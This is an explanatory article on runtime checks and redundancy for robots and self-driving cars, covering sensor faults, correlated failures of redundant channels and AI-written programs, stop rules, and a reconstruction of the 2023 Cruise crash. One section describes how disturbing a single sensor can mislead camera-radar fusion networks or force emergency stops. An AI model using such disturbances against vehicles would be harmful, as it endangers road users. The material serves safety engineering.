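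Different types of test can break such ties. One might check whether an obstacle has vanished while it should still be in view, or whether the car's estimated movement is physically possible. A similar test on flight 888T, checking whether each sensor's angle of attack changed as the aircraft slowed down, would have identified the two frozen sensors without a vote. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020), an earlier paper from the same project, suggests calculating diagnosability before a vehicle goes on the road, so that designers can add tests where needed.

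Real tests also make mistakes, so Antonante and colleagues offer a probabilistic version. In their "Noisy-OR" model, each fault has its own chance of making a test fail, independently of the others. Suppose a test compares two detectors, a fault in either one has a 90% chance of making it fail, and a healthy detector causes a false alarm 2% of the time. The test then passes with probability 0.10 × 0.98 = 9.8% if one detector is faulty, and 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% if both are. But if the detectors tend to miss the same obstacles, the test should be more likely to pass when both are faulty, because two obstacle lists with the same gap match. The framework allows other formulas that could represent shared errors, but the designers would have to know about those errors and estimate how often they occur.

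The researchers tested their methods on the driving software Apollo in a simulator. Some algorithms identified faults more accurately than common alternatives. In realistic scenarios, they detected failures early enough to stop the car before an accident. They typically ran in less than five milliseconds. Combining tests from several moments improved the results slightly.

### False disagreement

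Two sensors can also disagree when the plan is sound and both are measuring correctly. To compare a camera with a LiDAR, software has to know where each sensor points and when it took each reading. An error in the direction or the time makes the same object appear in two places.

Suppose a car drives towards a parked van at 15 m/s, and the camera's clock is 0.1 seconds out of step with the LiDAR's. Camera and LiDAR readings with the same time stamp were then taken 0.1 seconds apart. The car travels 15 × 0.1 = 1.5 m in that time, so the two measured distances to the van differ by that much. A check that allows a difference of 1 m raises an alarm every time the car approaches a stationary object at this speed.

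A calibration error can grow with distance. If a knock has turned the camera by 1°, an object 10 m away appears 0.17 m to one side, and one 60 m away appears 1.05 m off. A *stale frame* is an old image that the software treats as new, for example because the camera has frozen and the driver software keeps passing on its last picture. The error grows for as long as the picture stays the same.

| Fault | Van 10 m away, closing at 15 m/s | Van 60 m away, closing at 15 m/s | Van 60 m ahead, moving at the car's speed |
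| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clocks 100 ms apart | 1.5 m | 1.5 m | 0 m |
| Camera turned by 1° | 0.17 m | 1.05 m | 1.05 m |
| Image frozen for 0.5 s | 7.5 m | 7.5 m | 0 m |

The pattern of errors can help identify the fault. An error that grows with closing speed suggests a timing problem, while a sideways error that grows with distance suggests a turned sensor. But a timing fault may not show in steady traffic, because the car ahead stays at the same distance. A frozen image of an empty road may also match the LiDAR data until something enters the road.

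Designers could stop the false alarms by allowing a difference of 2 m, but the check would then accept a planner that places a pedestrian 1.5 m from their true position. Correcting the readings before comparing them is usually better. If a LiDAR scan has an accurate time stamp, software can calculate where the van should be when the camera takes its picture. This also works when data arrive late, but not when the time stamp is wrong. Giving each sensor its own clock exposes an error that a shared clock would hide, but the clocks then have to stay synchronised.

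Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, classify the faults of cameras, LiDARs and radars by their cause. Their taxonomy, from November 2026, has five categories:

- *Hardware faults* include dead camera pixels and an ageing laser diode that shortens a LiDAR's range.
- *Environmental faults* include fog, mud on a sensor's window, and radar reflections that create "ghost" objects.
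- *Calibration faults* are errors in a sensor's position, direction or internal settings.
- *Software faults* occur in a sensor's own processing, before any neural network receives the data.
- *Synergistic faults* arise when several causes interact.

A fault's category depends on its cause rather than its symptoms, so heat can appear twice, because it can bend a component or slowly shift the calibration. The researchers cite studies of heat-related calibration drift in both LiDARs and radars. A hot day could therefore affect two sensors that share no parts, and engineers who treat the sensors' calibrations as independent may overestimate how much comparing the sensors protects against faults.

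Possenti and colleagues also released software that adds faults to recorded sensor data. It has 94 fault routines, each with four levels of severity: 41 for cameras, 27 for LiDARs and 26 for radars. The software labels every altered frame, so developers can measure whether a monitor detects the fault and identifies the right sensor. The software could fill a gap, because existing datasets mostly cover bad weather and contain few hardware or software faults. The paper shows examples of altered data but does not test any monitors on them. The routines also imitate a fault's symptoms rather than its physical cause, so a monitor that scores well might still miss a real sensor wearing out.

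### Hazards outside the sensor's range

A check can miss a hazard that its sensor cannot register, even when the check works correctly. LiDAR depends on reflected light, and Possenti and colleagues list highly absorptive surfaces among the causes of missing echoes. If a matt black trolley absorbs the laser light, the check may receive no points from it. Software that treats a lack of points as free space will then let the robot drive into the trolley. Similarly, a forward-facing ultrasonic sensor at the top of a staircase detects nothing ahead, just as it would in an open corridor.

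A stricter check counts space as free only if a laser beam has passed through it and reflected back from something behind it. This check would mark the area around the black trolley as "unknown" instead of "free". But the beam may also fail to return in a large hall, because the far wall is out of range, or on a wet floor, which may reflect it away from the sensor. The stricter check would often stop the robot in both places.

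Adding more sensors of the same kind does not fix a blind spot. Three LiDARs would all miss the black trolley and report a clear path. It therefore helps to state in advance what a check can detect, as Perception Simplex's detectability condition does for obstacle height and distance. A sensor's position also matters. In Guan and colleagues' experiment, the tray rim hid some failures from the camera.

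Checks that look only for obstacles are also limited because they do not predict what an obstacle will do. Suppose a car is travelling at 13 m/s, and a pedestrian is standing beside the road 20 m ahead, 1.5 m from the car's path. The check correctly finds the path clear. The pedestrian then walks towards the road at 1.5 m/s and enters the path one second later, when the car is 7 m away. Braking at 7.5 m/s², the car needs 13² / (2 × 7.5) = 11.3 m to stop. It could have stopped in time if it had braked when the pedestrian began to walk, but its path was still clear then.

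The check could instead brake for anyone who might reach the path in time. The car takes 1.5 seconds to cover the 20 m, and a pedestrian can walk 2.3 m in that time, so the car would have to brake for most people on a narrow pavement. To brake less often, the check would have to distinguish a pedestrian who is about to cross from one who is waiting for a bus. Designers usually leave such judgements to a learned model, and a simple obstacle check exists partly to avoid relying on one.

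### Deliberate interference

Most sensor faults are accidental, but an attacker can choose a disturbance that exploits a system's weaknesses. Using several types of sensor makes this harder. To make a nonexistent car pass a comparison between camera and radar, the attacker would have to create evidence of it in both visible light and radio waves, with matching position, timing and movement. To hide a real car, the attacker would have to remove the evidence of it from both.

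This protection depends on the software comparing the sensors. Many driving systems instead use *fusion*, combining the data in one neural network, as MAIA does with images and forces. If the network relies mainly on one sensor, false data from that sensor may be enough to make the network's output wrong.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues studied this problem in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (October 2026). They took recordings from nuScenes, a public dataset of real drives, and altered either the camera images or the radar data, leaving the other unchanged. Eight disturbances blurred or distorted the images, and three corrupted the radar points. They measured how much each disturbance harmed five open-source fusion programs, two that detect objects and three that estimate distances.

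Camera disturbances substantially worsened both tasks, and even moderate ones caused severe errors. Radar disturbances had smaller effects, especially on object detection. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how the programs combine the sensors' data. The programs depend heavily on the dense detail in camera images, but they often filter radar's few points or give them less weight.

The small effect of the radar disturbances may therefore be due more to the programs than to radar itself. If the programs make little use of radar, corrupting its data does little harm, but correct radar data can also do little to make up for a bad image. The undisturbed radar didn't prevent the severe errors when the camera images were wrong. Having two types of sensor may thus give a car much less redundancy than one would expect.

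The researchers simulated the disturbances in recorded data, so the study doesn't show how easily anyone could produce them on a road. They didn't disturb both sensors at once. They also didn't test programs that combine the raw data at the start, because none had usable public code.

Zhou and colleagues propose four main defences. The system should estimate each sensor's reliability separately, check whether the sensors are consistent, and weight each sensor by its current reliability. If one sensor degrades badly, the system should switch to a mode that does not need it. The researchers based these design proposals on the measurements but did not test them.

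The consistency check has to use each sensor's data before fusion, because fusion would hide any disagreement. Even then, an attacker who only wants to stop the car needs to disturb only one sensor, because the disagreement may trigger an emergency stop. Switching to a reduced mode avoids the stop, but the software must then choose which sensor to drop. If it drops the wrong one, the car continues with only the disturbed sensor.

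## How independent are two checks, and what is independence worth?

Suppose a robot has two channels, each a complete path from a sensor to the brakes, and it hits something only when both fail. If each channel fails on one run in 10,000, multiplying the two rates gives one collision in 100 million runs.

The chance that both channels fail equals the chance that the first fails times the chance that the second fails *when the first has failed*. The figure of one in 100 million uses the second channel's ordinary failure rate instead, which assumes that the second channel is no more likely to fail on runs where the first fails. That assumption is often reasonable for parts that wear out at different times. But as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out, the success of redundant hardware against wear doesn't automatically carry over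 to design faults in software.

Engineers who build protective systems such as emergency shutdowns allow for shared causes with the *beta factor*, β. This is the share of a channel's failures whose cause also makes the other channel fail. If each channel fails with probability p, then:

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p at 0.0001 and β at 5%, the first term is 0.000005 and the second is 0.000000009. Both channels fail together on about five runs in a million, 500 times the rate given by simple multiplication. Making each channel ten times more reliable would reduce joint failures only tenfold, instead of a hundredfold. A third channel would hardly help if the shared cause disabled it too. Halving β would halve the joint rate.

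### Situations that are hard for everyone

Two channels can also fail together without sharing any parts. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained why this happens with separately written programs in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, and their argument applies to any two channels developed in the same way.

Let θ(x) be the difficulty of situation x, meaning the chance that a randomly chosen channel fails in it. If two teams work without any contact, the chance that both of their channels fail in situation x is θ(x)². Averaging over all the situations that the robot meets gives:

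P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term, the squared mean, is the rate at which independent channels would fail together. The second, the variance of the difficulty, is zero if every situation is equally hard and positive otherwise. Channels developed this way therefore fail together more often than independent ones whenever difficulty varies.

Suppose the difficulty, meaning the probability that a channel fails, is 0.001 in 90% of situations and 0.1 in the other 10%. The mean is 0.0109, so independent channels would both fail with probability 0.00012. The true figure is 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.0010, more than eight times as high, because a failure is evidence of a hard situation. When the first channel has failed, the situation is hard 92% of the time, so the second channel fails 9.2% of the time instead of 1.1%.

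Majority voting has the same problem. In a situation of difficulty θ, a vote of three channels fails with probability 3θ² − 2θ³. In the example, this averages 0.0028, about a quarter of the failure rate of one channel but eight times the rate if the channels failed independently. Voting raises the failure rate in situations where a channel fails more than half the time. At a difficulty of 0.6, a single channel fails 60% of the time and a vote of three fails 65%.

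### Methods with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both channels come from the same pool of possible designs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to channels developed by different methods, each with its own difficulty. The joint failure rate becomes:

P(both fail) = E[θ₁]E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to fail in the same situations. If one tends to do well where the other does badly, the covariance is negative, and the two fail together less often than independent methods would. For example, suppose a camera and a laser each have a difficulty of 0.1 in 10% of situations and 0.001 in the rest.

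| Where the two channels struggle | Chance that both fail | Relative to independence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the same 10% of situations | 0.00100 | 8.4 times |
| In unrelated situations | 0.00012 | the same |
| Never in the same situation | 0.00002 | 0.18 times |

A camera that works poorly in the dark and a laser that works poorly with glass might come close to the bottom row in a hospital where the glass corridors are always lit. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* considers a negative covariance unlikely in practice, but notes that the Eckhardt–Lee result is then the worst case. So using different methods is still worthwhile, even if they share some weaknesses.

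### A checker that may have no faults

In 2012, Bev Littlewood and John Rushby proposed a way to multiply two probabilities for a complex channel paired with a very simple one, without assuming that the channels fail independently. The method multiplies the probability that the complex channel fails by the probability that the simple channel contains any fault at all, rather than by the simple channel's failure rate.

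Suppose the planner makes a dangerous mistake on one run in 1,000, and engineers think there is a 1% chance that the checker has a fault. A checker with no fault catches every mistake, and a faulty one at worst misses them all. The chance of an uncaught mistake on a given run is therefore at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000.

This multiplication is sound because whether the checker's software has a fault doesn't depend on the situation the robot meets. A hard situation can make a faulty checker more likely to fail, but the calculation already allows for the worst case, in which a faulty checker fails every time the planner does.

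The argument favours checkers simple enough to verify, such as the geometric obstacle detector in Perception Simplex, which Bansal and colleagues later extended. It doesn't help when the checker is a large neural network, which almost certainly fails in some situation. If the chance that the checker has a fault is close to 100%, the bound is about the same as the planner's failure rate.

The 1% is also a degree of belief about one piece of software. Every robot in a fleet runs the same checker, so if the checker has a fault, every robot could make an uncaught mistake on up to one run in 1,000. A fault-free checker is one that meets its specification, so engineers have to allow separately for errors in the specification and for broken sensors.

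### What a camera and a LiDAR miss together

In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) measured how often camera and LiDAR systems miss the same objects. They ran one neural network on camera images and another on LiDAR data from the same drives in the nuScenes dataset. For each of 187,544 labelled objects, they recorded whether both networks found it, only one did, or neither did.

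The table gives the miss rates that follow from these results. The column for independent misses multiplies the two miss rates in each row, a calculation that isn't in the paper.

| Distance | Camera model misses | LiDAR model misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
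| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| All objects | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |

Within 10 m, adding the LiDAR model to the camera model reduces the share of missed objects by a factor of 3.6. The factor would be 6.4 if the two models' misses were independent.

The camera and LiDAR models' misses are much more strongly linked beyond 50 m than within 10 m. Within 10 m, the LiDAR model misses 28% of the objects that the camera model missed and 13% of those it found. Beyond 50 m, these rates are 76% and 17%. The ratio of observed joint misses to the number expected if the models missed independently falls from 1.8 at close range to 1.2 beyond 50 m, but this doesn't show a weaker link, because the ratio can't be large when both miss rates are high.

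Distance is one reason for the overlap, because a distant object covers few pixels and reflects few laser pulses, but it accounts for only about a quarter of the excess, at least when divided into these four bands. The shares in the paper imply that the bands contain about 8%, 42%, 29% and 21% of the objects. If misses were independent within each band, the models would both miss about 23.6% of all objects. That is 2.3 percentage points above the 21.3% in the bottom row, while the observed figure is 9.9 points above it.

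Occlusion probably accounts for some of the rest, since a pedestrian behind a parked van is hidden from both a camera and a LiDAR on the same roof. Differences between types of object can't explain all of the excess, because it also appears within a single type. If misses were independent, 12.1% of cars would be missed by both, but the observed figure is 23.0%.

Shared training data could be another cause. Both networks learned from nuScenes, so both may do badly on an object that rarely appears there, such as a person on a mobility scooter. Cao and colleagues' results don't show whether training data or physical causes are responsible, and the remedies differ. Developers could train the second network on other data or replace it with a geometric detector, but neither change would reveal a pedestrian behind a van. The car needs a sensor in a different place to detect that pedestrian, or else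 it has to slow down.

Some objects suit one sensor much better than the other. The camera model alone found 16.8% of traffic cones but only 2.9% of trucks, because a small cone reflects few laser pulses.

The study counts an object as missed if a network fails to find it in a single frame, even if that network finds it a moment later or the object is nowhere near the car's path, so these miss rates are not accident rates. The 187,544 labels also come from only 6,019 frames, and successive frames often show the same object, so the figures are less precise than the number of labels suggests.

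### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

The best-known test of independence compared programs rather than sensors. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked students at universities in Virginia and California to write the same program separately. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, based on 15 conditions, many of them geometric. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests, which were different for each version so that they wouldn't filter out shared faults. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random cases and compared 241 outputs per case with those of a well-tested reference program.

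The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with the 127 expected if failures were independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed at once on two of those cases.

Some pairs of programs were almost completely dependent. Program 8, written in Virginia, failed on 323 cases, and program 20, written in California, failed on every one of them. If their failures had been independent, the expected overlap would have been less than one case.

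Knight and Leveson traced shared failures to mistakes in reasoning. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer tested for an angle of 0° and forgot that 180° also makes a line. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases.

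Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of this kind of redundancy at UCLA, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that its programmers had followed no rigorous development process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. In a UCLA experiment with six programs, they had found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance.

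*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* is convincing on the question of independence. Knight and Leveson pointed out that different faults can make programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults doesn't test independence. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed the algorithms, which left less room for diversity than Knight and Leveson's own specification did. And a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, in which one of the critics took part, had reached the same conclusion as theirs.

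Another objection, from Mark Joseph, matters more for robots. He argued that a redundant system gives a wrong answer only if its programs fail in similar ways, because otherwise their outputs visibly differ. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. This is true of a missile interceptor, but a delivery robot can usually stop when its channels' outputs differ, so joint failures are most dangerous for it when both channels produce the same error.

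Redundancy still helped in the experiment. The average program failed on 0.07% of cases, while the average group of three, using majority voting, failed on 0.004%, roughly an 18-fold improvement. The published counts imply that if the programs had failed independently, the group rate would have been about 0.0001%, an improvement of more than 600-fold.

### Programs written by AI models

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI models in place of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They gave the original specification to 23 models through five coding tools and asked for versions in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of these then ran a million cases without a failure.

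Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with 115 expected from independent failures. This ratio of 3.7 is lower than the 1986 ratio of about ten, but it doesn't show that the AI-written programs were more independent, because one program failed 10,469 times and its chance overlaps with the others make up about three quarters of the expected 115. Within each language, the excess was far larger, with 419 joint failures against 24 expected for Python, 5 for Rust and 3 for Pascal. Shape of Code gives somewhat different counts for each language but also finds a large excess.

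Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. For the points (0, 0), (5, 1) and (10, 0), that circle has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 also contains them. Programs written by different companies' models and in different languages made this mistake. Of the 146 pairs of failing programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same cases.

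Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the method is useful. However, more than half of the 387 came from the worst program, which the other two members of a group could easily outvote. Voting couldn't remove a mistake that two members shared, so the worst groups still failed 419 times. None of the programs written with OpenAI's Codex tool failed, so choosing the right tool would have worked better than voting.

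*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found similar limits. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. On ordinary inputs, an average of 65.9% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict. On extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted values, the average was 71.8%.

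In the same study, voting among three programs from different models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 27% for three programs from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, so rewording the request when a model checks its own work is unlikely to make the check much more independent. Even the best pairing of models was slightly less reliable (97%) than the best model alone (98%).

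Nogueira and colleagues' test assumes that every input within a category is equally hard. Some of the dependence it detects may therefore come from differences in difficulty between inputs (the Eckhardt–Lee effect) rather than a shared way of reasoning. The distinction matters little for estimating how often two programs will fail together, but it matters for reducing that number. The study also left out the largest models and used contest problems, which are very different from a robot's surroundings.

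### Measuring dependence

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a measure for software security that would also suit a planner and its check. It compares how often the check misses the planner's own mistakes with how often it misses mistakes from an unrelated source:

ρ = miss rate on the planner's mistakes / miss rate on independently created mistakes

A ρ of 1 indicates independence, and a higher value means the check tends to fail where the planner does. Suppose the planner makes a dangerous mistake on 2% of runs, and the check misses 10% of the mistakes that engineers insert but 40% of the planner's own. Then ρ is 4, and an uncaught mistake occurs on 0.8% of runs instead of 0.2%. Ghanem recommends calculating ρ separately for each type of fault and recalculating it whenever either model changes. The paper reports no measurements, and a high ρ may partly mean that the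 inserted mistakes were unusually easy to spot.

Developers can test whether two checks are independent by counting the failures that each one misses and the failures that both miss. In the CheckVLA tests, the policy's own uncertainty missed 73.6% of failures and the separate world model missed 35.4%. If these misses were independent, both checks would miss about 26.1% of failures. They both missed 25.2%, so the two signals were close to independent on those failures.

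Such comparisons require a record of what happened that comes from neither channel. Cao and colleagues could count joint misses only because people had labelled the objects. For a robot, developers may need human reviewers or external cameras to provide that record.

Measuring how often a check misses mistakes also requires enough mistakes to test it on. A check that misses 10% of mistakes will miss three out of 30 on average, but by chance it will miss six or more about 7% of the time. So a check that misses six may still have a true miss rate of 10%. Measuring a miss rate of 10% to within five percentage points takes about 140 of the planner's mistakes. A planner that errs on 2% of runs would take about 7,000 runs to make that many, and one that errs once in 10,000 runs would take 1.4 million.

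Directly confirming a very low joint failure rate takes far longer. If n independent runs produce no joint failure, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below five in a million therefore takes 600,000 such runs. At ten minutes per run, 100 robots working around the clock could finish them in six weeks. Showing that the rate is below one in 100 million would take the same robots 57 years.

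Aviation sets an even stricter target for critical systems, one failure in a billion hours. Confirming it would take about 340,000 years of operation without a failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low failure rates.

At more moderate rates, developers can save time by testing mainly in hard situations and weighting the results by how often those situations occur. In the Eckhardt–Lee example, both channels fail on 1% of runs in the hard situations. Ten thousand runs there would produce about 100 joint failures, enough to estimate the rate to within 20%. Tests in ordinary use would need ten times as many runs to produce as many failures. The saving depends on knowing which situations are hard, and the estimate leaves out any that the developers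 didn't think to test.

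## What should the robot do after an alarm, and does acting on it help?

An alarm helps only if the robot's response suits the fault and takes effect in time. The table lists the usual responses and the kinds of mismatch each one suits.

| Response | Mismatch it suits | How it can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | An obstacle the planner missed, or an unexplained fault in a robot that can safely stand still | The robot is walking, flying or blocking traffic |
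| Slow down | A weak or ambiguous sign, such as a few high residuals | The fault gets worse while the robot keeps moving |
| Replan | A changed world or an outdated plan | The new plan starts from the same wrong state estimate |
| Repair a sensor input | One sensor with an offset or a stuck reading | The diagnosis picks a healthy sensor |
| Switch to a fallback | A fault in the planner | The fallback relies on the same faulty part |
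| Ask a person | A scene the software can't interpret, in a robot that is already safe | The answer comes too late |

### The time budget

Suppose a vehicle is driving at 10 m/s towards an obstacle its planner has missed. Detecting the mismatch and switching to the brakes takes 0.5 seconds, and the vehicle brakes at 5 m/s². It travels 5 m before it starts to brake and another 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 m while braking, so it needs 15 m to stop.

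| Distance when the mismatch appears | Speed at impact |
| --- | --- |
| 15 m | 0 m/s |
| 12 m | 5.5 m/s |
| 8 m | 8.4 m/s |
| 5 m or less | 10 m/s |

A monitor that detects a mismatch only when the obstacle is closer than 15 m can be correct every time without preventing a single collision. An alarm at 12 m still softens the impact, but one at 5 m makes no difference. A test that counts every alarm before the collision as a success would score both alarms equally.

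The vehicle needs more room when the response is slower. At this speed, it would travel 3 m during CheckVLA's 0.3-second replanning and 140 m during the 14-second wait for Sentinel's video model. Qin and colleagues list this kind of delay as a drawback of directing robots with large general-purpose models, even though such models can revise their actions from feedback.

Slowing down early leaves more time to react. At 5 m/s, the same vehicle stops in 5 m, so with an obstacle 15 m away it has 2.5 seconds to react, instead of 0.5 seconds at 10 m/s. But braking from 10 to 5 m/s takes one second and 7.5 m, so the vehicle has to start braking on weak evidence, before the alarm is confirmed.

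### The Cruise crash

A *minimal risk condition* is the stopped state that a self-driving car should reach after a fault. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the name is misleading, because the industry definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not one that minimizes it. For example, a car that stops in its lane can block a fire engine. In 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise faced heavy criticism in San Francisco because its cars had obstructed traffic and emergency crews.

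On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian at a crossing in the city and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. Koopman reconstructed what happened next, using two investigations Cruise had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Times are in seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
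| −0.78 | The pedestrian enters the car's lane, 6.6 m ahead |
| −0.25 | The car sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The car hits her at 30 km/h, and its software classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip puts the car into a degraded mode, and it begins to slow down |
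| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The car dragged her about 6 m and severely injured her. Exponent concluded that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have avoided the collision.

The emergency stop was the right response. Any movement was dangerous with a person under the car, though pulling over might have been right after a side impact because it clears the lane. Exponent found that the car pulled over because of errors about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The car's body blocked much of its LiDARs' view of her. A side camera showed her lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them.

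The car paused for only 0.05 seconds before moving again, so nobody could check its diagnosis. Remote operators in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact. Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's public utilities regulator, cites a company interviewer's notes from conversations with two of them, whom Quinn Emanuel could not interview itself. One said they had seen the pedestrian land on the bonnet and heard the bumps, and the other said they had seen the car already pulling over. If these accounts are right, an operator might have kept the car still had it waited. Koopman recommends that after any collision a car wait briefly for remote help, and not move until its software has located every nearby pedestrian, including anyone under the car. This would sometimes leave a car blocking a lane unnecessarily.

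The wheel-slip check had no information about the pedestrian, but it ended the dragging by detecting that the car wasn't moving as it should. Without the check, the car might have dragged her for up to 30 m. However, the check took effect two seconds after the wheel began to spin, and the car then took another three seconds to come to a gradual stop.

Both investigations have limits as evidence. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and its owner, General Motors. The law firm mainly examined what Cruise had told regulators, not the safety of its cars. The published version of Exponent's analysis is redacted. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and accused the company of not disclosing the dragging. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles.

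### Stop rules for a racing car

A robot can choose a response without a full diagnosis if its designers set rules in advance for how serious each combination of mismatches is. Shan, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward the Cognitive-Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence*, describe such rules for a full-size autonomous racing car that reached about 256 km/h on a track in Abu Dhabi.

The car estimates its position and speed from an inertial unit, satellite positioning, LiDAR, wheel-speed sensors and a separate Kistler speed sensor. Each of three checks selects normal driving, a degraded mode with lower speed and more cautious planning, or an emergency stop.

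| Check | Degraded mode | Emergency stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing signals | Kistler sensor | Inertial unit, wheel speeds, or both satellite and LiDAR positions |
| Speed comparison | Not used | Kistler speed disagrees with the wheels or the estimate |
| Residuals against the estimate | Any residual above a lower limit | Kistler residual above a higher limit, or satellite and LiDAR residuals both above it |

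The last two checks trigger a response only when more than a set share of the readings in a sliding window exceed the limit. If the window holds ten readings and the share is 60%, seven must exceed the limit, so a single spike cannot trigger a response by itself.

If only the satellite position differs from the estimate, the car slows down and can still rely on the LiDAR position. If both positions differ from the estimate, the estimate may be wrong, as it was on the HAKUTO-R lander, so the car stops without determining whether the estimate or the sensors are wrong.

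Under the rules, a missing Kistler signal is less serious than a wrong one. Software can detect that a signal is missing and leave it out. But if the Kistler and wheel speeds disagree, the Kistler sensor may have failed or the wheels may be slipping, and the car can't determine which.

The car always follows the most cautious of the three verdicts, so two quiet checks can't outvote a correct alarm. On flight 888T, by contrast, the frozen sensors outvoted the working one. Following the most cautious verdict also causes more false alarms. If each check needlessly stops the car in 1% of races, the three together do so in up to 3%.

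In an emergency stop, the car brakes immediately and keeps its heading as far as possible. From 256 km/h, it would need 127 m to stop even if it braked at 20 m/s², and holding its heading for that distance on a bend could take it off the track. Shan and colleagues set the limits separately for each vehicle. They don't report how often the rules prevented a crash or stopped a car that had no fault.

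### Repairing a sensor input

A walking robot that freezes mid-stride may fall over, so it is often better to correct the faulty reading and keep walking. *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail* (Ziegler, Özen and colleagues, 2026) does this for a closed policy, one whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose internals are not. The tests used a simulated Go2, a four-legged robot.

The method first fits a simple model that imitates the policy. The model splits each joint command into a regular gait, which repeats every stride, and a correction, which is the sum of contributions from the individual sensor inputs. The monitor flags a correction if it differs by more than two standard deviations from the usual correction at that point in the stride. It then adds up how much each sensor has pushed the flagged corrections in the abnormal direction and attributes the fault to the sensor with the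 highest total.

The repair depends on the sensor. If its reading normally varies a lot over a stride, as a joint angle does, the software replaces it with the usual value for that point in the stride. Otherwise it estimates a constant offset, b, and subtracts it. At every step it updates the estimate from the reading, z, and the usual value, z̄:

b(t) = 0.99 b(t−1) + 0.01 (z(t) − z̄(t))

At 50 steps a second, the estimate reaches half of a constant offset after 1.4 seconds and 90% after 4.6 seconds. The original policy still chooses every action, using the corrected reading.

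Ziegler and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the sensor to repair, each in 640 runs with injected faults. The repair tests covered 20 of the 37 faults in the diagnosis tests.

| How the software chose the sensor | Faults identified | Runs with successful walking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No repair | – | 259 (40%) |
| Most unusual readings | 8 of 37 | 248 (39%) |
| Imitation model made of decision trees | 5 of 37 | 277 (43%) |
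| Gait-and-correction model | 27 of 37 | 429 (67%) |
| Gradients from inside the policy | 33 of 37 | 408 (64%) |
| Researchers supplied the right answer | 37 of 37 | 451 (70%) |

The same repair method barely helped when the diagnosis was poor. Repairing the sensor with the most unusual readings led to slightly fewer successful runs than doing nothing. One fault can change how the whole robot moves, which makes many healthy sensors give unusual readings, and replacing a healthy sensor's reading removes correct information. The decision-tree model predicted the policy's normal actions as accurately as the gait-and-correction model did, so accuracy on healthy runs doesn't show that a model can diagnose faults.

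In these tests, the software had diagnosed each fault from earlier runs. When it had to detect, diagnose and repair the fault during the same run, 382 runs succeeded (60%). The repair saved 128 runs that would otherwise have failed, but caused five to fail that would have succeeded. The alarm came a median of 5.5 seconds after the start, almost always at the first moment the design allowed, so a robot that fell earlier got no help. The monitor raised no alarms in 64 runs without a fault, some of which included a hard push, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 5.7%.

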